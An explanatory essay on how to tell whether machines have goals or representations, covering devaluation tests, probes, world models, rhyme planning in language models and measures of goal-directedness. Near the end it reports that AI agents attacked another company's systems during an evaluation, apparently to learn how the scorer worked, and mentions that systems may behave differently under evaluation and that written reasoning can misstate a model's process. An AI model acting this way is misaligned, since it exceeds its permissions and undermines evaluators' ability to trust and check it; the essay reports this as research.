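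A later experiment gives better evidence about what the connections do. In 2008, Yuichi Yamashita and Tani taught a small humanoid robot to handle a block by guiding its arms through movements such as lifting it and moving it from side to side. The robot's network had fast-changing and slow-changing units, and it learned only to predict the robot's next sensations and arm positions. The experimenters did not mark where one movement ended and the next began. After training, the fast units encoded the individual movements and the slow units encoded their order. The experimenters then taught the robot new sequences by changing only the connections of the slow units, and the robot reused the movements it had already learned.

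That last step matters because it doesn't depend on how anyone labels the units. If the fast units hadn't contained the movements in a reusable form, retraining the slow ones alone shouldn't have worked. So the network developed a division of labour that its builders didn't put there, although they did supply the two speeds. But it only divides up movements, and the robot had no reason of its own to move the block. It lifted the block because its teachers had lifted its arms. White and Tani mention a well-known puzzle for theories based on prediction, which is to explain why an agent that tries only to avoid surprise would ever leave a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

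## Criteria for attributing goals and internal representations to machines

Whether Yamashita and Tani's block-lifting robot or a robot vacuum cleaner has a goal depends on the criteria for having one, and philosophers, neuroscientists and psychologists have proposed very different criteria. Under one, a colony of simulated ants would count as having a goal even though it has no plan, while under another, probably no robot built so far would qualify.

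### Goals and functions

An action can be useful without having that use as its goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water each day. When experimenters change the light with lamps, the plankton move to keep the brightness around them roughly constant. The goal of the movement is constant light, but its function, the benefit for which evolution selected it, is probably to avoid predators. If a lamp made the water beside a hungry fish the right brightness, the plankton would presumably swim to the fish, achieving the movement's goal but not its function.

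Things that don't act can have functions too. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is.

Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, uses "goal" more narrowly, for an objective that the agent represents and that regulates its behaviour. The agent compares the objective with the world and, if the two differ, looks for an action that would make them match. He calls an effect a function if it reinforces or selects a behaviour but the agent doesn't represent it. So the plankton have a goal only if something inside them represents the right brightness. This definition separates goals from functions, but it is easy to meet. A digital thermostat seems to qualify, because it stores a temperature, compares it with the room's and switches on the boiler when the room is colder.

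Castelfranchi also describes an intermediate case, the anticipatory classifier, in which a situation triggers an action together with an expectation of its result. For example, an experienced driver brakes at a red light and expects the car to slow down, without having considered how to slow it. The habit strengthens if the car slows, and she is unpleasantly surprised if it doesn't. Her expectation can be wrong, but the red light triggered the braking and the expectation only accompanied it.

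Many machines make predictions, but the driver's case shows that a predicted outcome can accompany an action without being its goal. An experimenter can test whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the action stops.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists use this test on animals. They train a rat to press a lever for a particular food, then let it eat its fill of that food. According to Pennartz and colleagues, a rat that was pressing for the sake of the food soon presses much less. If pressing has become a habit, the rat carries on because the lever still triggers the movement. An anticipatory classifier would presumably fail the test, since the food would still arrive and confirm the expectation.

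Machine learning has a similar distinction, between model-based and model-free learners. For example, suppose two simulated animals each have two levers. Lever A delivers food, worth 0.8, and lever B delivers water, worth 0.6. Both animals always press the lever with the higher value, so they press A. Then food loses all its value.

The model-based learner stores the outcome of each lever separately from the value of each outcome. Because lever A leads to food and food is now worth 0, the learner presses B at once.

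The model-free learner stores only one number for each lever, V, which sums up how well pressing it has turned out. After each press, V changes by the rule

new V = V + 0.1 × (reward − V),

where 0.1 is the learning rate. When the reward is 0, each press of A reduces its value by a tenth:

0.8 → 0.72 → 0.648 → 0.583.

After three worthless presses, the value of A is below 0.6, and the learner finally switches to B.

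How quickly the model-free learner switches depends on its learning rate. At a rate of 0.01 it would need 29 presses that produce worthless food, but at 0.5 it would need only one. An experimenter who looked only at how quickly the behaviour changed could therefore mistake a fast model-free learner for a model-based one. The first press after the food loses its value is the most informative, because neither learner has yet pressed a lever and received worthless food.

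If a learner switches on that first press, its choice probably depends on a stored link between the lever and a particular outcome. The light-and-warmth unit had no such link. The test also gives some evidence about content. If the learner turns away from A when food is made worthless, and from B when water is, then it expects food from A, not just something good. An experimenter could then devalue a single flavour of pellet. Each such test rules out some descriptions of what the learner expects, although others will always remain, as they did with the frog.

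A model-free learner can also pass this test if it stores separate values for each action when hungry and when full. If it has often pressed A when full, the value of A in that state will already be near 0, so it will switch to B on the first press. To rule this out, the experimenter has to make the food worthless in a way that is new to the learner, for instance by making the learner ill after a meal for the first time.

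Passing the test doesn't show whose values the learner is acting on, or whether it experiences anything. A programmer could write the model-based learner in a few lines and set the value of food to 0.8 by hand. Pennartz and colleagues accept that neither anticipating the value of an outcome nor connecting it with an action strictly requires consciousness.

Their definition of goal-directed behaviour also requires knowledge that the action causes the outcome, which calls for a different test. Suppose that food follows half of an animal's presses and never comes otherwise. Pressing then raises the chance of food by

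0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

If the experimenter starts delivering food half the time when the animal doesn't press, the difference between the probability of food with a press and without one becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Food still follows half of the presses, so a learner that strengthens whatever comes before food will keep pressing. An animal that knows what its presses cause can stop, because pressing no longer makes food more likely.

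### A robot that can plan or follow habits

Evers and colleagues discuss a robot control system that contains both kinds of learner. They want to say when a system is aware in a minimal sense. Doctors usually define awareness as the capacity to process information, hold it in short-term memory and perhaps retrieve it from long-term memory, but this definition doesn't clearly separate aware from unaware processing. Evers and colleagues therefore require, at minimum, that a system select relevant information and use it intentionally to achieve its goals. They also require more than model-free processing, which only turns inputs into outputs.

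A further component of the robot's control system selects which learner to use. The model-based learner works out the long-term effects of actions, which makes the robot flexible but takes a lot of computation. The model-free learner needs less computation but is more rigid. If this robot were tested with the two levers, the result could depend on which learner was in control. Similarly, someone who flicks a light switch during a power cut may know that the power is off. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a system has no model.

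Evers and colleagues conclude that the robot selects information relevant to its goals and adopts the most effective strategy, and that this may be enough to credit it with an important dimension of awareness. They call it minimally autonomous because its human designers defined the reward. But they decline to call it intentional, because nothing indicates that it acts on an internal drive such as willingness. They reach a similar conclusion about the Adaptive Agent, a DeepMind program that forms hypotheses about unfamiliar tasks and tests them by exploring.

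This verdict is hard to reconcile with their definition of intentionality as goal-oriented action, since they say the Adaptive Agent is capable of such action. The missing drive must be a further requirement, but they don't explain how to detect one. If a drive is an internal variable that pushes the system to act, an engineer can add it, as with the robot that weighed a delivery against an overheating motor. If it has to be a felt willingness, a system needs experience to count as intentional, so their conditions can't be a neutral test of whether a machine is aware.

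They also say that a system is capable of subjective experience if it uses information intentionally and attaches a value to it. They can hardly mean a stored number by "value", because the simulated animals in the lever example had stored numbers.

A goal probably doesn't have to originate in the agent either. Castelfranchi points out that people form intentions to carry out duties and orders that come from someone else. For example, an accountant who submits a tax return by the legal deadline didn't choose the deadline, but her intention to meet it is still hers. She also wants to keep her job and stay out of court, and she could decide that a late return is worth the fine. The robot seems to lack any other goal that would give it a reason to adopt or reject the one it received.

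### Six indicators and a verdict from 2019

Pennartz and colleagues put goal-directed behaviour and model-based learning first among six indicators of consciousness. The others are:

- brain structures and activity like those that accompany consciousness in humans
- detecting stimuli much as humans do, along with judgements about one's own perception
- memory of what happened, where and when
- susceptibility to illusions and ambiguous pictures
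- skilled behaviour in space, such as treating objects as stationary while one's own eyes and body move

They don't regard any single indicator as proof. They want to combine the results into a graded judgement, as doctors do with the Glasgow Coma Scale when they add up an unresponsive patient's reactions. Rats and birds do well on all six indicators, although some of the evidence is thin. The indicator from brain anatomy is hard to apply to machines.

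Ambiguous pictures are the most relevant to aboutness. The front face of a cube in a line drawing can appear to be at the lower left or the upper right, and people see it switch while the lines stay the same. If an animal's responses switched in the same way, the drawing alone couldn't explain them, and it would be reasonable to say that the animal was interpreting what it saw. Switching would be weaker evidence of interpretation in a robot if a programmer had made it alternate between two answers.

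Pennartz and colleagues concluded in their review that none of the machines of 2019 was conscious. In the image-recognition networks of the time, signals passed in one direction, from the picture to the label. They thought this left no place for an internal model of the scene, and they saw more promise in networks that model the causes of their inputs. They were also unimpressed by skilled robots such as Honda's humanoid Asimo, which could kick a football into a goal but would repeat the same movements at the next show. A robot that opens a door may even contain a representation of its goal, such as leaving the building, because somebody programmed it in, and the definition of goal-directed behaviour does not exclude such cases.

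For that reason, the review sets a stricter test for machines than for animals. Researchers should watch a robot for a long time, as they would a wild animal, in changing circumstances where no stock solution works. The review's example is a group of orcas that make waves together to drive a seal off the ice. Each whale has to take account of the ice, the seal and the other whales. According to the review, no known robot came close to passing this test.

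Part of this verdict is out of date because the Adaptive Agent improvises in unfamiliar tasks, which is some of what the review found missing. The worry about pre-programming also changes when a system learns from experience. Nobody writes its individual responses, but its training may have included the situation that the tester considers new. As with the animal that had already pressed the lever when full, the tester needs to know what the system has encountered before.

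### What happens after a failure

The devaluation test looks at what an agent does when an outcome loses its value, while Barandiaran and Rama are more interested in what the agent does when it fails. They point out that if goals were simply attractors, death would be the ultimate goal of every living thing, since all living things eventually die.

The criteria for attributing a goal apply to three stages of an action. The action must begin in relation to the goal. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note on the pavement wasn't walking there to get it, although she then bends down to pick it up. During the action, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances and try another method if something blocks the way. The outcome must also affect what the agent does next. It moves on after a success, but after a failure it adjusts its method, tries a different one, or gives up and turns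 to another goal that makes sense given the first. A faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme doesn't respond to outcomes in this way, so it isn't pursuing a goal.

A robot vacuum cleaner that can find its way round a chair to its dock goes surprisingly far towards meeting the criteria for having a goal. If someone removes the dock, the machine searches for a while, records an error and stops. Barandiaran and Rama wouldn't count this as giving up a goal, because the failure produces only an error label. They think machines typically fail by their designers' standards, without consequences for the machines themselves.

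On this account, the consequences for an animal come from a network of habits and skills that depend on one another. Walking to the fridge is a means of getting a drink, which may be a means of welcoming a guest, and failure at one level creates a problem at the next. The highest-level end is to maintain the whole network. A single habit that reinforces itself isn't enough, and the account compares it to a parasite. These criteria don't mention cells, so a robot whose habits sustained one another might in principle qualify.

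Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. A few seconds later, the baby reaches for A. They attribute this to a conflict between the memory of reaching for A and the short-term memory of the toy at B.

The model-free learner makes a similar mistake when it keeps pressing lever A, so the mistake alone doesn't show that the baby has a goal. The baby's other behaviour is better evidence. If someone moves the box while a baby is heading for it, the baby changes course. After an unsuccessful search, babies look at the adult more, as if the result had surprised them. Experimenters also report that some babies go straight on to search at B, which shows that those babies are looking for the toy.

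Barandiaran and Rama still distinguish such behaviour from intentional agency, which requires the agent to reorganise its own goals and priorities. They suggest that the babies can't fully do this during the task. Being able to reorganise goals is necessary for controlling them, but it would be too strong a requirement for aboutness, because the babies' surprise already seems to be about the missing toy.

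The account also allows for goals that nobody can reach. A musician may spend years preparing to play in a famous hall that the city has since demolished, and the goal still organises her practice. But her practice might look the same if she were preparing for a different hall, so an observer would need other evidence to know which hall she had in mind.

### Quasi-intentionality in simulated ants

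*From simple rules to quasi intentionality* (Sarosiek, 2025) proposes a much weaker criterion, which doesn't require any part of the system to have a goal. A system is quasi-intentional if, as a whole, it prepares before a disturbance arrives (anticipation), adjusts its activity over successive rounds (adaptation), and preserves patterns that have worked (retention). The inspiration is a species of ant that builds barriers out of pine needles, although no ant has a plan of the barrier.

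In the simulation, ten ants start on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and each can sense only what is within three cells of it. An ant carrying a needle drops it with a probability of

0.1 + 0.4 × (local density ÷ highest density so far)².

The probability is 0.1 on bare ground, 0.2 at half the highest density and 0.5 at the highest, so needles tend to collect where there are already some. Each time a place keeps its needles for another ten steps, it becomes 1.2 times as attractive. The memory is therefore in the ground, not in the ants. Every 500 steps, the program halves the structure everywhere.

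Sarosiek ran the simulation 300 times. The evidence for retention is that the structures before and after a disturbance overlapped by 80% on average. The evidence for adaptation is that average stability rose from 790 in the early rounds to 7,086 in the late ones. Anticipation was weak. Building activity before a disturbance didn't reach the set threshold, and the ants had no information that one was coming.

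Even the stronger results may have simple explanations. The stability score counts how many steps in a row a place has kept at least one needle, so a pile's score rises every round just because the pile survives. Halving all the piles also leaves them in place, which would help produce a large overlap. Sarosiek suggests checking this by removing the changes in attractiveness and seeing whether the ants still rebuild the same structures.

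The criterion would admit many systems. A river bed deepens with successive floods, and if part of the bank falls in, the next flood tends to reopen the old channel. That looks like adaptation and retention, so only the anticipation condition would exclude the river, and the ants barely met that condition. Sarosiek doesn't claim that the colony predicts or represents anything, and acknowledges that its standards of success come from settings outside it. On these results, quasi-intentionality is a name for organisation that depends on its own past, which may be necessary for intentional states but is far from sufficient.

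### Comparing the criteria

The table shows what each criterion demands of a system.

| Criterion | Internal model? | Self-set goal? | Self-maintenance? | Experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represented goal (Castelfranchi) | Only a representation of the goal | No | No | No |
| Devaluation test | Yes, of what each action leads to | No | No | No |
| Six indicators (Pennartz and colleagues) | Yes, for model-based learning | No, but pre-programmed behaviour counts for little | No | No, but the indicators are meant as evidence of it |
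| Minimal awareness (Evers and colleagues) | Yes | Not stated, but they look for an internal drive | No | Unclear, because it depends on what a drive is |
| Teleological behaviour (Barandiaran and Rama) | No | Yes, in that the goal must belong to the system's own organisation | Yes, of a network of habits | No |
| Quasi-intentionality (Sarosiek) | No | No | No | No |

The columns for models and self-maintenance are largely independent. A bacterium maintains itself, possibly without a model, while the model-based lever learner and many computer programs have models but don't maintain themselves. The conditions for regulatory intentionality are unusual because they include both self-maintenance and learning but not metabolism.

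Whether a machine has goals of its own and whether it represents anything are different questions. If a programmer sets the value of food for a machine that learns which lever to press, the machine's goal may not be its own, but it can still be wrong about which lever delivers food. A system could also have something at stake without representing it. Someone who denies that a machine has its own goals therefore needs a further argument to show that none of its states is about anything.

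Inspecting a system's internal workings could also settle some questions that its behaviour leaves open. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if it is guided by an internal program containing the goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that people judge animals to be goal-directed without being able to see any such program. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is.

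Engineers can often look inside a machine. An animal that had already learned what to do when full would behave just like a model-based learner, but its memory would contain only values for the levers and no record of what each one delivers. In a trained network, nobody has labelled the numbers, so researchers need other methods to find out whether some of them serve as that record.

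## Tests for representations and goals in trained AI systems

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

To find out whether a network's activity carries a certain piece of information, researchers usually train a probe, a small program that predicts the information from the activity. For example, they might record a language model's activity as it processes the names of a thousand cities, then train a probe to predict each city's latitude. If the probe is also accurate for cities it wasn't trained on, the activity contained information about latitude. Most probes are linear, which means they only multiply each number in the activity by a weight and add up the results, so they can't do much computation of their own.

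A probe can score well by memorising labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task, in which researchers give every word a random label and train the probe to predict that instead. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech but also 94% on random labels, the first score is weak evidence about the network.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Suppose a network controls the greenhouse vent with two internal units. The first, h₁, is 1 when it is warm, the second, h₂, is 1 when it is light, and the vent opens when

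0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂

reaches 0.5. A probe can read warmth perfectly from h₁, yet h₁ has no effect on the vent. An experimenter can discover this by intervention, which means changing the activity and watching the output. Setting h₁ to 0 on a warm, bright day changes nothing, whereas setting h₂ to 0 shuts the vent.

On Dretske's account, a state has content only if it indicates something and controls behaviour because it indicates that thing. A probe tests whether the state indicates something, allowing for a few exceptions, and an intervention tests whether it controls behaviour. Neither method examines how training selected the connection between the state and behaviour, which determines whether the state controls behaviour because of what it indicates.

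Interventions need checks because damaging almost any part of a network changes its output. According to *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), an edit should change the targeted information without corrupting other information. Its effect should also differ from that of a random edit or an edit to the wrong target. If the network simulates events over time, a single edit should produce the whole sequence of events that would follow from the changed situation.

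### World models in games and puzzles

AI researchers call a network's internal model of its surroundings a world model. The best-known early evidence of one comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over the discs they trap. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. It never received a picture or description of the board, but the team could use probes to work out from its activity which discs were on which squares. When they altered the activity so that one disc changed colour, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that even linear probes worked if they were trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move,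 rather than whether it was black.

After such an edit, the network has an internal state that doesn't fit the game, and it predicts illegal moves as a result. That is close to misrepresentation, and the standard it violates comes from training, which strengthened whatever led to correct predictions. It is less clear whether the state is about discs on squares or only about which lists of moves allow the same continuations. For a network that receives only lists of moves, the two always go together, as food and small dark moving things do for the frog.

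*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applied both methods to IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. IRIS uses a transformer, and DIAMOND uses a diffusion network like those that generate pictures. In both, linear probes read the state of the game almost as well as more powerful probes, with a gap of at most 0.06. The interventions gave correlations above 0.95, which the paper presents as confirmation that the networks use this information.

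*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) tests whether networks that solve a small Rubik's cube rely on their internal models of it. The experimenters replaced the network's internal state for the actual cube with its state for a different one. Both cubes were the same number of moves from the solution, between 3 and 11, and no move was good for both. If the network then chose a good move for the second cube, it had relied on the substituted state. This happened more often in networks whose training included explicitly learning a model of the cube. Two networks that solve the same puzzle may therefore rely on their internal models to different degrees.

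These are small, closed worlds, and results from more open ones are less clear-cut. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) states that language models often react instead of predicting, lose track of changing situations and fail when the structure of a task changes. In a 2024 experiment, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in New York. It gave good directions on ordinary journeys but did much worse when the researchers forced detours. A person who knew how the city's streets connect would normally cope with a closed street, so the network may have learned many turns that work on familiar routes without learning those connections.

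### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards over 250 million steps. This model-free agent had no built-in model of the game, but its network might have learned one.

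The levels had four boxes and four targets on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another probe did the same for the agent's own movements. The simplest probes had 160 weights, yet they did far better than probes that worked from the visible board. The agent's internal activity therefore contained predictions about its own future actions that a simple probe couldn't read off the board.

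When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows tended to join up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one level, the agent's activity first contained a short route that wouldn't have worked, then a longer one that did. By changing this activity, the researchers could make the agent form and carry out a different plan. The planning appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to play better when given extra computing time before a move.

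The arrows were sometimes wrong, and one published plan lacks a step it needed. So these states can fail by a standard that bears on what the agent does, which is whether the boxes reach their targets. They resemble the prior intentions that Tekülve and Schöner built into their painting robot, but no engineer designed these states. The researchers did, however, choose to reward the agent for solving levels.

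*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines how a Sokoban-playing network plans. The activity encoding a plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, and the network failed a level that needed a longer route. The researchers used their account of the planning mechanism to adjust the relevant weights, after which the plan extended further and the network solved the level. This repair is better evidence for the account than labelling a pattern of activity would be, because a wrong account probably wouldn't have led to a working repair. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess network to longer plans and alternative moves.

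### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses possible rhymes for the second line of a couplet before writing that line. In principle, a language model could instead improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. The report appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for research into how neural networks work.

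The researchers had split the model's activity into features, components that each respond to something fairly specific, such as words that rhyme with "it". One prompt included the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Changing the features had this effect only when it was done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some.

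In one published example, the model ended a line with "a timid hare" when the "rabbit" feature was injected. A feature that only made the word "rabbit" more likely wouldn't explain that. The feature seems to be about a kind of animal, or at least a group of related words.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that finding a future word in a model's activity isn't enough to establish planning. If a model always continues 0, 2, 4, 6 with the next even number, a probe may be able to predict its output many steps ahead, although the task needs no plan. They require an internal state that causes the later word (forward planning) and also causes the model to prepare for that word (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires a component to encode a future word and to influence the words before it.

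The choice between "a" and "an" in English gives a simple test of whether a model plans ahead. To call someone who handles financial records an accountant, a model has to produce "an" before it produces "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All usually produced "a" when it was correct, but only the largest was reliable with "an". It had features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. Where the smaller models failed, multiplying these features by five often corrected the error. Boosting random features didn't help. The effects on "a" were close to zero, presumably because "a" is the more common article and a model can produce it without a plan.

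Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The largest model then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. But the words it wrote before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any more likely. These models mostly started the second line without having selected a particular rhyming word, and retrieved the rhyme from the first line near the end of the second.

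*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probing and intervention in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break of a couplet could often predict the rhyme, especially in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of trials. It had almost no effect in any other model, because those models continued to use the last word of the first line. Relying on probes alone would therefore have led to the false conclusion that Llama-3.1-70B used a plan at the line break.

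The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 attempts each, and its 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%. The mechanism gives this result some support, because just five components that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break accounted for about 90% of the effect.

A planned word is a modest goal. It lasts for one line, and the model has it because training on text rewarded good predictions. But studying it inside the model serves part of the devaluation test's purpose, by locating a state for a particular outcome and showing that the steps towards that outcome depend on that state.

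### Inferring intentions from behaviour

When researchers can't inspect a system's internal activity, they have to work from its behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines when an agent intends an outcome. The agent intended the outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to bring about the outcome.

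In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Say that the payout is worth 10 to him and the garage 2. Burning it gives him

10 − 2 = 8,

and leaving it alone gives him 0. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 10, so he would no longer want to burn it. He therefore intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0. So he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew that the fire would do so. When an agent has several reasons that are too weak individually, the definition looks for the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test together.

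The calculation uses the agent's own model of the world. In another example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. The definition thus allows an agent to intend something under one description but not another, just as Mary can believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can.

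Since an AI system's model of the world is hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test. The experimenter makes the outcome certain in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. An agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far right learned to run to the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it ran on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it. On the original levels, the two agents would have seemed to have the same goal.

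The test is harder to interpret with language models. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it gave advice about aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get him an ambulance. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A simpler explanation is that the added sentence drew attention to the purpose of the instructions. It is difficult to guarantee an outcome in a conversation without also changing the text the model responds to.

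The behavioural version also counts far too many systems as having intentions. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if the room will be warm whatever happens, so by this test it intends to warm the room when it turns the boiler on. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with the original definition for an agent that chooses the best policy under every change to its environment and changes policy only for a strict gain, but few real systems come close to meeting these conditions.

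### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

Later in 2024, three of the paper's authors, MacDermott, Belardinelli and Everitt, published a measure of goal-directedness with James Fox. It asks how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, explain it with a mouse in a maze that may or may not be looking for cheese. At a junction with two exits, the score is roughly

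average of ln(p) − ln(0.5),

where p is the probability that the cheese hypothesis, with some allowance for mistakes, gives to the turn the mouse takes. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that turns at random scores 0.

If a mouse scores poorly on a test of finding cheese, it could lack interest in the cheese or have a poor sense of smell. A 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues is meant to distinguish between a lack of motivation and a lack of ability in language models. It estimates a model's capabilities, then compares the model's performance with the best those capabilities would allow.

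Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, offers two measures for deciding who is responsible after an autonomous system has caused harm. Agency is how much the system's choices could have changed the probability of the outcome, and the intention quotient is how far its actual choices raised that probability within the available range. Suppose that the most careful driving would have made a collision 10% likely and the most reckless 90%. The agency is then 0.8. If the car's actual driving made a collision 70% likely, the intention quotient is

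(0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75.

A high quotient doesn't by itself distinguish an intended collision from a side effect, since a car that is only trying to arrive early may drive just as dangerously. Ward's definition distinguishes the two, but it requires a test that nobody can run on the accident itself. The thesis uses variations of the original scenario to gather further evidence.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the broadest of these measures, the Functional Intentionality Test, as a guide to how much human oversight an AI system needs. Evaluators score the system from 0 to 4 on five features: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without instructions), commitment over time, and coherence. The average determines a level from 0 to 4. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little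 supervision would average about 3.0, putting it at level 3.

An average can hide important differences. A system that scores 3 on everything averages 3.0, but so does one that scores 4, 4, 0, 4 and 3 and never starts anything by itself. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores so that designers can, for example, shorten a system's memory to reduce its commitment over time. They describe the test as unvalidated and warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

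The test measures behaviour that resembles having intentions, which is narrower than having states that are about something. A low score is therefore no evidence that a system lacks representations, and we can't use a high score to identify what any of its states are about.

### Does having a goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that none of these methods measures an objective property. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures how well a system fits an observer's model of it. Another observer with a different model could get a different score, and neither observer would be wrong.

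Some of their examples concern technical faults. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so MacDermott's measure gives a score of 0 both to a mouse that searches desperately and to one that wanders about. This limitation comes from testing the mouse in an empty maze, and the two mice would score differently if the maze contained cheese.

They also ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or relief from hunger, and more conditions can always be added. As with the devaluation test, some rival descriptions will always remain, but experiments can rule out others. The CoinRun agent might have been after the coin or the end of the level, and moving the coin showed which. The experimenters chose which two descriptions to compare, but the agent's behaviour determined the result. Similarly, the measured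 length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but Norway's coast is longer than Belgium's when both are measured with the same ruler.

Another argument concerns systems that respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This makes a goal hard to measure, but not relative to an observer. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves remark that a failure to measure something may only mean the model is inadequate.

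They object to looking inside a system because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. A probe trained on one network may therefore fail on another. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse is searching for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Both points are sound and give good reasons not to look for a universal goal detector. But if the mouse's history or surroundings determine that it is after cheese, then an observer who thinks otherwise is mistaken. The example therefore counts against the view that goals are entirely internal, but goals could still be objective.

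Their experiment is less convincing. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But weights are a poor place to look, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. The studies of Sokoban and rhyming instead examined activity during a task. An experimenter could also test each network on both tasks and see which it did better. If that revealed the training task, there would be a real difference between the networks that the classifier had missed.

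List, by contrast, argues that if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour much better than any alternative, that is evidence that it is an agent. In the same way, people treat the success of gravity in explaining the motion of planets as evidence that gravity exists, not as a matter of interpretation. For List, the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is a sign of agency but doesn't make the system an agent, just as a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

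The comparison with gravity works best where competing explanations make different predictions, as they did in CoinRun. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same behaviour in every possible test and correspond to the same internal activity, List's argument gives no reason to prefer either, and Rajcic and Søgaard may be right that the choice is up to the observer. They concede that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather study agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can record how persistently an agent behaves under changing conditions without first deciding what its goal is.

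### Motives and beliefs of working agents

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems during an evaluation and that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked. This kind of attribution is based on records of what the agents did and wrote, and on a judgement about which motive best explains them.

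A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined language models that had learned noughts and crosses through rewards. On a board with six empty squares, a model wrote that only one was empty and miscounted the noughts, but still chose the best move. On another board, it wrote that its opponent would have to reply on an occupied square. The study concludes that only an examination of the model's internal activity, not its written reasoning, can settle whether it plans.

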